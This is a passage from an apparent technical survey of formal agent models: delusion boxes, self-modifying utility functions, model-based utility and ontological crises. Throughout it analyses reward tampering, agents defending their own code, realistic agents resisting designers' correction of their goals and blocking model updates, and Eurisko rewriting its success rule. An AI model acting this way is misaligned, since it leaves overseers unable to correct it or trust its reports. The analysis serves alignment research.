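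Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the gambit promises 1 per step forever but gives nothing if the offer is false. A reward maximiser accepts if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the offer is genuine. It gives up its intelligence because it no longer expects to need it, so it can't reconsider if the offer turns out to be false. Yampolskiy (2014) reports in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that Orseau and Ring found that the goal seeker and the knowledge seeker also rewrite their code under pressure from the environment, while an agent that wants only to preserve its original code does not.

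In "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents", Ring and Orseau let the environment change the agent's code as well. The code is stored in the world but run by an infinitely fast computer outside it. At each step the agent chooses an action, a program for the delusion box and a proposed version of its own code. The environment then returns the code that will run next. The agent evaluates the future with its present utility function, but takes into account that a different program may choose its later actions. It can "die" in the sense that percepts keep arriving but the program that pursued its goal is gone.

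For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets utility 1 at each step when its code is the original and 0 otherwise. Like AIXI, it can stop exploring too early. If an environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, the agent eventually stops taking that action and never finds out whether it has become safe.

The reward maximiser can turn into a survival agent. Ring and Orseau show this for a special case in which the only alternative to its code is a simpleton that sets the delusion box to show a reward of 0. The original agent sets the box to show 1, so its reward is 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. It still receives true information about the world alongside the false reward, so it can watch for threats. This is worse for its designers than an idle agent, because the agent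 has a reason to defend itself. The equivalence holds for an agent that knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau think it is reasonable to expect learning agents to approach the same behaviour.

The goal seeker and the prediction seeker also want to protect the code that operates the box, but they can't see danger while using it. The goal seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box to fake reaching its goal. It might not use the box at all if the real goal is easy and safe to reach. The prediction seeker has a harder choice, because looking out for threats lowers its utility by exposing it to observations it may fail to predict.

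The knowledge seeker also needs to keep its code intact, since a simpleton can't choose experiments. Survival isn't enough, though, because even an intact agent learns nothing in a world it can fully predict. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Their argument supports the narrower claim that this agent pursues the goal its designers wrote down, but doesn't show that the goal is safe.

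### Three ways to judge a change of goal

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues work out when this is true. In their model, each action consists of an ordinary action in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time, which exaggerates what real agents can do. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a single policy can already specify a different response to every history.

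Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for legal moves and wins. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Whether it does so depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Let $u_t$ be its present utility function and $\pi$ the policy it is evaluating, and let $u_{t+1}$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ be the utility function and policy it will have after the action. The three possibilities are

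$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & Q=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}+\gamma V^{\pi}\big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & Q=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t+\gamma V^{\pi}\big]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & Q=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t+\gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents score every future step with their current utility function. The ignorant agent assumes $\pi$ will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself, while the realistic agent predicts what its modified self will do.

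Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. The agent averages 0.6 per move while it tries to win, and would average 0.1 if it stopped caring. Each agent then compares keeping its utility function with making a good move and exploiting the bug at the same time:

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of exploiting the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

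The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step, for a total of $1/(1-0.9)=10$. No policy can do better, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that exploiting the bug is always optimal for it. Predicting its future behaviour correctly wouldn't stop it, since that behaviour would also score well under the new utility function. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its new utility. It might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down.

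Something similar happened to Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries. Eurisko could change its own heuristics and goals. Yampolskiy recounts that it once rewrote its rules overnight so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, and then did nothing until morning. Lenat responded by preventing the program from changing the code that measured success.

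The ignorant agent is indifferent between the two options because it expects to keep playing well either way. It might exploit the bug by chance, or damage its own circuits while carrying out some other plan. Everitt and colleagues note that agents designed as if their actions could never affect themselves are typically ignorant, and AIXI is designed this way.

If the realistic agent changes its goal, it gets 0.6 for its present move but expects only 0.1 for each later one, which adds $0.9\cdot 0.1/(1-0.9)=0.9$, so it keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. If the agent installed a successor that would act worse after some possible percept, it would lower its expected utility compared with taking the same action in the world and staying unchanged, because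 it gives every percept a positive probability. An optimal policy therefore never installs such a successor, and the same reasoning applies to each later policy. The designer doesn't have to penalise self-modification, and the agent can still make harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the same decisions faster.

Hibbard proved an earlier version of this result for an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement, in an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program. Everitt and colleagues point out that this rule would also stop an ignorant agent from changing its policy, because such an agent is merely indifferent to changing. Their theorem doesn't assume the rule and covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. It doesn't determine what a later policy would do after histories that can't occur.

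### What the guarantee depends on

Everitt and colleagues assume that percepts don't depend on what the agent has done to its own policy or goal. This assumption fails if others can see the change and respond to it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an agent might change its utility function to become better at cooperating, bargaining or making threats. Suppose an agent gets 0.5 utility per step alone and could get 0.7 with a partner who can inspect its utility function and works only with agents that value keeping promises for its own sake. A realistic agent would adopt that value because doing so serves its present goal.

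The agent must also predict the effects of its modifications, and in the model it is simply given these predictions. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study agents that approve a modification only after finding a suitable proof about it. If its means of reasoning about its successors are too weak, such an agent can't approve even obviously good changes, but if they are too powerful, they can become inconsistent and let it approve obviously bad ones.

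Small errors in an agent's choices also matter more when it can rewrite itself. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends the model to agents that are not perfectly rational. Suppose an agent's discount factor is 0.9 and it accepts any action whose value is within 0.1 of the best. Everything after the next 44 steps is worth at most $0.9^{44}\cdot 10\approx 0.097$, so the agent might install a policy that works perfectly for 44 steps and achieves nothing afterwards. An agent that couldn't rewrite itself would choose again at step 45, and that choice would also be within 0.1 of the best.

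An agent that keeps its utility function can still falsify the input to that function. The realistic chess player won't make its utility function return 1, but if its goal is to maximise the reward it receives, it may reprogram the chessboard to report a reward of 1 and stop playing chess, even though its goal hasn't changed.

When the guarantee does hold, the agent keeps its goals whether they are good or bad. If the designers of a realistic agent made a mistake in its utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also remove any exploration that lowers its expected utility, such as Thompson sampling, and would then no longer be guaranteed to perform well eventually. If its designers meant its initial utility function to change as it learned what they valued, it would have a reason to rewrite itself to stop learning.

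## Utility functions defined over a learned model of the environment

An agent that keeps its utility function may still falsify the observations the function takes as input. Hibbard therefore proposed computing utility from what the agent has inferred about the world instead of from what it observes. Hibbard drew the idea from everyday life. When Hibbard's dogs are out of sight, Hibbard infers that they are probably in the kitchen and, since there is no noise, probably resting. Hibbard cares about the dogs and judges how they are from a mental model of the house. A film on television changes what Hibbard sees but not this model, because Hibbard knows that films are make-believe.

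### The two steps

The agent first looks for the single candidate environment that best explains its history:

$$\hat\nu=\arg\max_{\nu}\; w(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

Here $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight of candidate $\nu$, and $\nu(h)$ is the probability it assigns to the percepts in $h$, given the agent's actions. By Bayes' rule, $\hat\nu$ is the candidate with the highest posterior weight. The candidates are finite programs that can use random numbers, and shorter programs have higher prior weight.

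Unlike AIXI's mixture, this model is computable. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* proves this using a program that lists the percepts in the history and so gives them probability 1. If that program is $n$ bits long, no program longer than $n$ bits can have a higher posterior weight, so there are only finitely many to check. The search time still grows exponentially with the length of the history.

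The second step uses the model's internal states, which may represent things the agent can't observe. If $z$ is a sequence of such states, the utility of a history is

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,\hat\nu)\;u_{\hat\nu}(h,z)$$

The function $u_{\hat\nu}$ scores state sequences in the model, and the sum averages these scores over the sequences that could have produced the history. The planner then uses $u(h)$ like any other utility function.

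While planning, the agent scores every imagined future with its current model. If observations in an imagined future could replace that model, the agent might score higher by seeking observations that make a more favourable model the most probable one.

### An example with one hidden variable

Hibbard's first example has three variables, each either 0 or 1, that follow these rules:

$$s_t=r_{t-1}\oplus v_{t-1}\ \text{ with probability } 0.99,\qquad r_t=s_{t-1},\qquad v_t=r_{t-1}$$

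The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, $s$ takes the opposite value. Without such slips, the variables repeat a cycle of seven steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ (visible) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $r$ (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $v$ (visible) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(A slip can also set all three variables to 0, where they stay until the next slip.)

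At each step the agent makes a guess. It gets utility 1 if the guess equals $r$ and 0 otherwise. It can also overwrite both of its observations with values it chooses, which makes this a simple delusion box. Its actions do not affect the three variables themselves.

The agent has to learn the rules. Two variables with two values each have only four combinations, too few for a cycle of seven, so there must be a third variable. If the agent overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle has usually continued unaffected, so the observations can't store the position in the cycle. Hibbard also wrote a short program that tests 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduce the cycle. Even so, Hibbard argues only that the agent is very likely to learn them. For example, the slips might coincide by chance with some of the agent's own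 actions, and the agent would then infer a connection that doesn't exist.

Once the agent knows the rules, guessing is easy as long as it keeps looking. The hidden $r$ is always the previous value of $s$, which the agent has already seen, so it scores 1 at every step. If it overwrites its observations for one step, it misses a value of $s$. It can calculate what that value should have been, but with a 1 per cent chance of a slip, so the expected score of its next guess is 0.99. Longer blindness costs more:

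| Steps in a row without a true observation | Expected score of the next guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.961 |
| 70 | 0.723 |
| 700 | 0.500 |

The agent gains nothing in return for this loss, because its utility depends on $r$ and not on what it sees. It therefore does not alter its observations. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives the accuracy of an agent that keeps looking as 0.99. Under the example's rules it should be 1, but the conclusion is the same.

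A goal defined by observations would lead to the opposite behaviour. Suppose the agent got utility 1 whenever its first observation was a 1. In the long run $s$ is 1 half the time, so an agent that left its observations alone would average 0.5, while one that overwrote them would get 1 at every step.

### When is it worth looking?

Hibbard's general reason for the result is that to maximise utility, the agent has to estimate the state of its environment accurately, which requires it to keep observing. He supports this with examples but doesn't prove it for any broad class of agents.

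Part of the claim does hold more generally. If the model is fixed and utility depends only on states that the box can't affect, overwriting an observation can change a plan's expected utility only by changing what the agent knows when it chooses later actions. Having less information can't improve those choices, so using the box never raises expected utility. It may not lower it either, in which case the agent has no reason to avoid the box.

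Hibbard concedes that this happens in a deterministic environment. If $s$ always followed its rule, an agent that had learned the rules could calculate $r$ forever without observing the environment. It would be indifferent to the box, and a slight advantage, such as saving the electricity its camera uses, would make it stop observing. It would then never find out if its model was wrong. Hibbard replies that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent can learn to predict it perfectly.

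In Hibbard's second example, however, the agent doesn't need every observation, even though the variable it observes changes at random. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random, and the agent has to predict the next value. It can be certain of three predictions out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it can average 0.875. If it always overwrites its observation, it averages 0.5, and Hibbard concludes that it won't delude itself. But the agent can still average 0.875 if it observes the variable only once every four steps, just after the value changes, and overwrites the other three observations.

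The agent looks when an observation might improve a later decision by more than the utility lost by looking. If each look in the first example reduced utility by 0.02, the agent would do better to skip one now and then, since skipping it loses only 0.01. Both examples also make observation unusually valuable by scoring the agent on its guesses. An agent whose goal is to keep a patient healthy would need observations only when they might change the treatment.

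### What the designer has to know in advance

The designer has to define the utility function before the agent has learned its model. How far this is possible depends on what the designer knows, and Hibbard distinguishes three cases.

- **The environment is completely known.** In chess, for instance, the designer can program the model in advance and define utility directly in terms of the pieces.
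- **The environment is partly known.** The physical world is too complex to program in advance, but the designer knows that it contains people, buildings, businesses and so on. The designer can describe some of these and leave the agent to find them in its model.
- **Nothing is known.** A model-based utility function is then impossible.

Hibbard doubts that any other kind of goal would do better in the last case. Even a reward-seeking agent depends on prior knowledge, because its designer assumes that the reward signal accurately reflects what the agent should be doing, which is a substantial claim about the environment. And to define a goal in terms of observations, the designer has to know which observations mean success.

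The proposal is meant for the partly known case. The designer writes a specification, which may include text, images, sounds or mathematical descriptions, and an algorithm matches it to a structure in the learned model. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 when "John Smith" is healthy, so the agent has to find both John Smith and his health in its model. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist but doesn't describe one, so the hardest part of the method remains open.

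In the first example, the specification picks out the variable that the agent doesn't observe, which works because the model has exactly one. The specification would match nothing if the model had no hidden variable, and would be ambiguous if it had two. Hibbard says that an agent without a match may fail or may keep learning to try to find one.

A specification can also match the wrong thing without anyone noticing. Suppose a model of the three-variable world replaces $r$ with a variable $x$ that is always its opposite. The rules become

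$$s_t=(\text{not } x_{t-1})\oplus v_{t-1},\qquad x_t=\text{not } s_{t-1},\qquad v_t=\text{not } x_{t-1}$$

with the same 1 per cent chance of a slip in $s$. This model predicts every observation exactly as well as the true one. But the hidden variable is now $x$, so the agent would guess $x$ and get $r$ wrong every time, and no observation could reveal the mistake. The agent chooses the right model only because its rules are three negations shorter. Hibbard notes that if a shorter program makes the same predictions as the true one, the agent will never select the true one, however long its history. For an agent that only predicts, this makes no difference. For an agent whose goal refers to the program's internal states, it can change the goal.

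Ordinary errors in the model matter too. Hibbard mentions an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair.

### Training before the goal takes effect

The agent can't pursue a goal defined over its model until it has learned a good model. Hibbard therefore starts it with a training utility function, which rewards learning, and switches to the mature utility function after some step $M$. A designer with experience of similar environments might estimate $M$ in advance. Alternatively, the agent can switch once its predictions are accurate enough.

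The agent has to try out the delusion box during training. In the second example, the goal concerns the variable in the environment, and the agent learns to distinguish this variable from the observation by overwriting the observation for a step or two and then seeing the old value return. If it had never done this, the two would always have been equal, the shortest model would have had one variable for both, and the mature goal would have referred to something the agent could overwrite.

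Hibbard suggests that the square knowledge seeker's utility function could be used for training. That may be enough in an environment with only occasional noise, but the KL agent's information gain would be a safer choice in a very noisy one.

In most real settings the agent should keep learning after step $M$, and Hibbard suggests mixing the two utility functions or alternating between them. But every revision of the model also revises the utility function. An agent that maximises its current utility function may therefore try to prevent these revisions, as the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues resist a change of goal. Hibbard recognises this conflict and notes that an agent that removed the updates would be stuck with its early, inaccurate version of what its designers wanted.

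One response is to separate learning from acting. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard describes a first agent that only builds and reports a model. Many separate, weaker agents interact with people on its behalf, so that its history includes the effects of actions. The first agent can't gain anything by reporting a false model, because the history it has to explain is already over. A second agent then uses the model to define its utility function and acts in the world. The second agent starts with a better model, but it still has to revise that model later, so the conflict returns.

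### A circle in self-modelling agents

Hibbard found another problem when designing agents that can judge whether to acquire more computing power. An agent with limited resources can't plan this by simulating its future self, because it would need the extra computing power to work out what it would do with it. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, has the agent learn from its own past instead. For each earlier step $i$, it calculates how well things have gone since it acted:

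$$\text{value}_i=\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

The denominator compensates for recent actions having had less time to produce results. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a steady utility of 0.5 per step, an action taken one step ago and one taken ten steps ago both have a value of 5. The agent adds these values to its history as if they were observations, infers a model of the extended history, and takes the action that the model predicts will have the highest value. If actions that brought more computing power have led to higher values, the model can capture this pattern.

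Combining this with a model-based utility function creates a circular dependency. The values depend on the utility function, the utility function depends on the model, and the agent infers the model from a history that contains the values.

Hibbard avoids the circularity by computing utility from a model the agent had at an earlier time step. For example, the model from step 99 determines the utilities, which determine the values that go into the model at step 100. The drawback is that the utility function always lags slightly behind the agent's latest knowledge.

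In the 2015 book, Hibbard uses models of the environment to determine utility and a separate model to predict the values of actions. Each environment model is inferred from the history before the action in question. Because the model that predicts values learns how the utility function changes over time, Hibbard expects the agent to have less reason to block the changes, but he has no proof that the agent's intended goal will survive.

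### Averaging over every program

Mennen's version of 2012 also applies utility to what happens inside a model, but it doesn't select a single model. In AIXI's formula, the rewards stand outside the sum over programs. Mennen moves the goal inside that sum and lets it depend on the program $q$:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m}u(q,a_1\ldots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

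As before, $U$ is the universal Turing machine and $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$. Each program is deterministic, so together with the agent's actions it determines everything that happens, including events the agent never observes. The utility function scores those events, and the agent averages the scores over all programs consistent with its history.

This matters when the agent is unsure which model is right. Suppose it is deciding whether to drain a pond to build a road. In one model, with a posterior weight of 0.6, the pond has no fish, and in another, with a weight of 0.4, it contains the last fish of a rare species. Building the road is worth 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and leaving the pond alone is worth 0.8 in both.

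| | Hibbard's agent | Mennen's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build the road | 1 | 0.6 |
| Leave the pond alone | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Survey the pond first, at a cost of 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Hibbard's agent treats its best model as certain, so it assigns no value to the survey and builds the road. It relies on its training phase to find out which model is right. Mennen's agent can value finding this out, so it carries out the survey, but it is incomputable if it considers all programs.

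Mennen concluded that this agent is in no danger of deluding itself. As with Hibbard's agent, falsifying percepts doesn't change what happens in the program, so it can't raise the score by itself. But this depends on a utility function that scores the right events in every program. *Save the princess*, Heinisch's reply to Mennen, is named after a case where designers want an agent to save a damsel in distress and get one that saves a princess in a Super Mario game. It includes a proof that an agent with a "well-specified" utility function won't build a delusion box. The proof assumes that the designers have identified every environment in which a box is possible and have given no value to using it there, which leaves most of the problem to them.

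Heinisch also proves that attaching a utility function $u_\nu$ to each environment doesn't allow the agent to pursue any goal that a utility function over histories could not express. One can always combine them into

$$u(h)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,u_\nu(h)$$

and an agent that maximises this single function makes the same choices. The advantage of Mennen's form is practical. It is easier to say what matters in each possible world than to work out the value of every sequence of actions and percepts. There is a technical advantage too. The weights $w(\nu\mid h)$ involve dividing by $\xi(h)$, so even if every $u_\nu$ is lower semicomputable, the combined function is in general only limit computable.

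Mennen was not fully satisfied with attaching utilities to environments instead of programs. An environment specifies only the probabilities of percepts, whereas a program also specifies events the agent doesn't perceive. For instance, the models with $r$ and with its opposite $x$ are different programs but the same environment, so a utility function attached to the environment can't assign them different utilities.

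Mennen's agent doesn't need a specification that matches something in one learned model, but its utility function must already define what to value in every program. A commenter on *Save the princess* points out that this assumes the ontology problem is already solved, since the function has to cover every set of objects and states that could describe a computable world. The commenter accepts that the proposal works if one of the programs is the world. But if the world is at least as complex as the agent, there may be no such program, and the agent has to rely on approximations. Evidence favours approximations that predict the agent's percepts well, but these may omit or misrepresent the things the utility function is about. Hibbard's agent chooses its model by the same standard, so the objection applies to it too.

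## What happens to a goal when the agent's ontology changes

An agent that computes utility from a model of the world has to decide what happens to its goal when it replaces the model. The goal can stay the same if the new model only corrects a few numbers. But the new model may have a different ontology and describe the world in terms of states and objects that don't appear in the goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In its example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined as a certain movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not fundamental, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent now predicts the world better, but it can't compare plans until it has translated its goal.

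### Programs with no common vocabulary

An agent with a universal prior has to handle many ontologies at once, not only after a scientific revolution. Its candidate programs all take the agent's actions as input and output the same kinds of percepts, but they needn't have anything else in common. One program may track the positions of atoms and another the values of a quantum field. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Ontology identification problem* describes a hypothetical program that simulates a whole universe in which an advanced civilisation works out what the agent's webcam will show next. To count diamonds according to this program, a utility function would have to find the civilisation and decode its thoughts, which would work only if the civilisation had already estimated the number of diamonds.

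The agent assigns weight to many programs that could describe its environment, so a goal stated in the vocabulary of one program is undefined for most of the others even before the agent has discovered anything.

### De Blanc's pair of maps

De Blanc works with models that have finitely many hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The programmer has defined utility on the states of the old model, $O_0$, and the agent now believes a new one, $O_1$. Both models have the same actions and observations.

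The aim is a map $\varphi$ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by that distribution. The map should depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. If the two models have nearly the same structure, the map should pair their states almost one to one.

To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second one, $\psi$, from old states to new ones, and requires that each model can simulate the other. For instance, one can predict the effect of action $x$ in the new model by translating the present state into the old model with $\varphi$, applying the action there, and translating the result back with $\psi$. The best pair of maps minimises the total KL divergence between the models' own predictions and these roundabout ones:

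$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\varphi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

Here $D$ adds up the divergences for all starting states. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in the two observation terms, which makes the matrix dimensions clash. This version follows the explanation in the paper's text.)

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and stepping towards a wall leaves it where it is. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program searched for the maps by hill climbing, which makes small improvements from a random start, and it found several local optima. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

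| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old corridor | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as its programmer would hope. This case was easy because the right end looks different from every other place. If $\varphi$ matched place 5 to the old right end with only probability $p$, the old model would assign probability $p$ to seeing the right end, while the new model assigns it probability 1. This would add $\log(1/p)$ to the divergence.

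The map is less accurate in the middle of the corridor. A step right from place 3 leads to place 4, but the simulation through the old model gives place 4 a probability of only 0.36 and place 5 about 0.5. Goals about the middle also translate less accurately. "Third from the left" and "one step from the right end" describe the same place in the old corridor, but places 3 and 4 respectively in the new one. If the goal is to be at that old place, the map assigns a utility of 1 to place 4 and about 0.5 to place 3, whichever description the programmer had in mind.

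De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes others will find better ones. The current method covers only finite models and takes too much computation for large ones. De Blanc also leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, or if the two models use time steps of different lengths.

The method is also no help when a goal has no counterpart in the new model. For example, an old model might have two states, one where a house is haunted and one where it is not, that look the same and never change. If the new model has a single state in their place, the criterion matches it to each old state with probability 1/2. An agent that wanted the house not to be haunted then gets a utility of 0.5 whatever it does, and the calculation does not show whether it should drop the goal or look for a substitute.

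### An agent told to make diamonds

The problem remains even when the goal is simple and physical. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, considers an agent that should produce as much diamond as possible. Its score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, summed over time. In Hutter's framework, a complete description of what happened is a program and a history of actions and percepts, so scoring the agent requires finding the carbon atoms in the program. Soares calls this task ontology identification.

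According to Arbital, the designer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since there may be something beneath quarks. Even a designer who knows all of physics may not know how the agent's model represents diamonds.

One could restrict the agent to hypotheses stated in familiar terms. Arbital's "AIXI-atomic" considers only universes made of classical atoms, so the same rule for counting diamonds works in all of them. But the real world is quantum, and when the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest classical universe that explains them contains an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to make diamond in the imaginary world around that computer, and it isn't clear what this would lead it to do in the real world.

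Letting the agent learn nuclear physics doesn't help if its goal still refers to atoms as basic objects. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a system meant to make diamond, whose programmers hard-coded a tool for finding atoms in its first world model. In a nuclear model the tool may find no carbon atoms, so every plan scores the same. The agent then chooses between plans based only on atomic models, even if it gives nuclear models a probability of 0.999999. A plan that would make a tonne of real diamond scores zero, and loses to one that would make a single gram if the atomic model were true.

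Common sense suggests that nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms the goal was about. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports no known formula for it, though de Blanc's criterion is a candidate for very small models. Even a good formula would have to settle questions of value. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and the original goal doesn't determine whether it counts. Arbital compares this to asking how far chimpanzees count as persons once we describe persons by the parts and abilities of their brains.

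A less drastic restriction than AIXI-atomic is to have the agent write its models in a language that can express any computable world but represents causes and categories explicitly. *Ontology identification*, a version of the same article on the Alignment Forum, suggests that a program could then search each new model for diamonds by their structure, much like Hibbard's matching of specifications, or look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This assumes that the models share a causal language and use it in a natural way. A causal network could also simulate some other program, which would make the diamonds as hard to find as before. If the agent instead asks its programmers about doubtful cases, it must be able to find the programmers in its new model.

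Soares suggests that the agent keep the same programmer-labelled examples whenever its model changes and work out again what the labels refer to. Soares considers this promising but far from a formal method, partly because it probably requires models that describe the world at several levels at once. For example, a model that included both stones and quantum fields could keep the stones when its theory of fields changed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also discusses ontological crises in connection with multi-level models.

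### Goals about percepts and experiments

An agent avoids this problem if its goal refers only to percepts, because these stay the same when its model changes. AIXI has such a goal, but de Blanc rejects this solution because such an agent may manipulate its reward signal, as the reward maximiser does with the delusion box.

Vanessa Kosoy looked for a goal that depends on the state of the world but still has a meaning in every model. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) points out that some goals are impossible to learn. If two states of a model differ in reward but lead to the same observations whatever the agent does, the agent can never learn which one it is in. Kosoy therefore treats them as one state. An "instrumental state" consists of the probabilities of all future observations under every possible course of action. Every model with the same actions and observations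 has such states, so a reward defined on them does not have to be translated from one model to another.

The reward function must be continuous, and a mixture of states must earn the average of their rewards, because no observation can distinguish the mixture from a lottery between them. Kosoy proves that the reward functions meeting these conditions are exactly those that some experiment could estimate without bias. The experiment must be certain to end, but the agent needn't always run it. In Kosoy's example, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to see the paperclips, but this ruins them. So it opens the shutter occasionally to learn which levers work, and otherwise keeps it closed and gets its reward for paperclips it can't see.

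Experiments can also separate the two goals that de Blanc's map conflated. To test for "third from the left", the agent steps left twice and should see the left end only after the second step. In the new corridor, only place 3 passes. To test for "one step from the right end", it steps left once and then right twice, and should see the right end only after the last step. In the new corridor, only place 4 passes. In the old corridor, place 3 passes both tests, but now the programmer has to choose the experiment. If the programmer has defined a reward only on one model's states, it is an open question how to extend it to all instrumental states. Kosoy sees no reason why de Blanc's map should give a valid answer, and suggests looking for the extension with the shortest description.

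The definition also has some of the weaknesses of percept-based goals. If the experiment for paperclips is to open the shutter and look, a convincing picture on the inside of the glass produces the same reward as real paperclips, so the designer needs an experiment whose result is hard to fake. The reward also can't depend on what happens after the agent is destroyed if the agent then receives the same blank percept forever. A bodyguard robot, for example, could not prefer a death that saves its client to one that doesn't.

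### Concepts that every good model must contain

Some hidden variables carry over to a new model even though nobody has defined them by an experiment. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents whose models give the same probabilities to two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable must make $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent once its value is known. The first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever variable the second agent uses, if and only if the first agent's variable can be determined from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone.

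The condition is sufficient because information present in both observables makes them depend on each other, so any variable that explains the dependence must contain that information. It is necessary because the second agent could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its hidden variable. Either one trivially accounts for the dependence, so the first agent's variable has to be a function of each one separately.

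Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which is encouraging for de Blanc's agent. Distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about one part from the details of another. If the quantum model makes the same predictions for thermometers in different parts of the region and explains why they agree, it must determine the temperature, even if it contains no classical atoms. The theorem allows for small errors, so the readings needn't be perfect.

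Many goals lack this protection. If someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, you can usually tell from either batch which side the coin favours, so any model that explains both batches must include this fact, at least approximately. You can't tell the tenth decimal place of the bias from either batch, and a model can explain the flips without it. The theorem also assumes that both models make the same predictions about the observables in question. An agent often changes its model because the new one predicts something different, and the guarantee then applies only if the difference doesn't involve those observables.

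### Goals about computations

Kosoy's second proposal gives up percepts as the common ground. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, described an agent whose hypotheses may each have their own space of physical states. What they share is a set of programs. Each hypothesis relates the state of the physical world to the outputs of these programs, and the agent's goal concerns which computations the world carries out. ("Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent's beliefs are sets of probability distributions, which it judges by the worst case, as with the credal sets of Wyeth and Hutter.)

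Kosoy and Appel considered giving every hypothesis a map from its physical states to the objects of value, such as paperclips. They rejected this because it would make some absurd hypotheses too simple. Once a hypothesis contains a definition of paperclips, it takes few extra bits to add a rule that a constant of nature doubles if all paperclips are red.

A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the physical world performs. Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and a lamp is red with probability 0.8 if the output is 0 and 0.3 if it is 1. The lamp's two distributions overlap by 0.5, so the probability that the world doesn't run the program is at most 0.5. If the probability of red were the same for both outputs, the lamp would give no evidence that the world runs the program.

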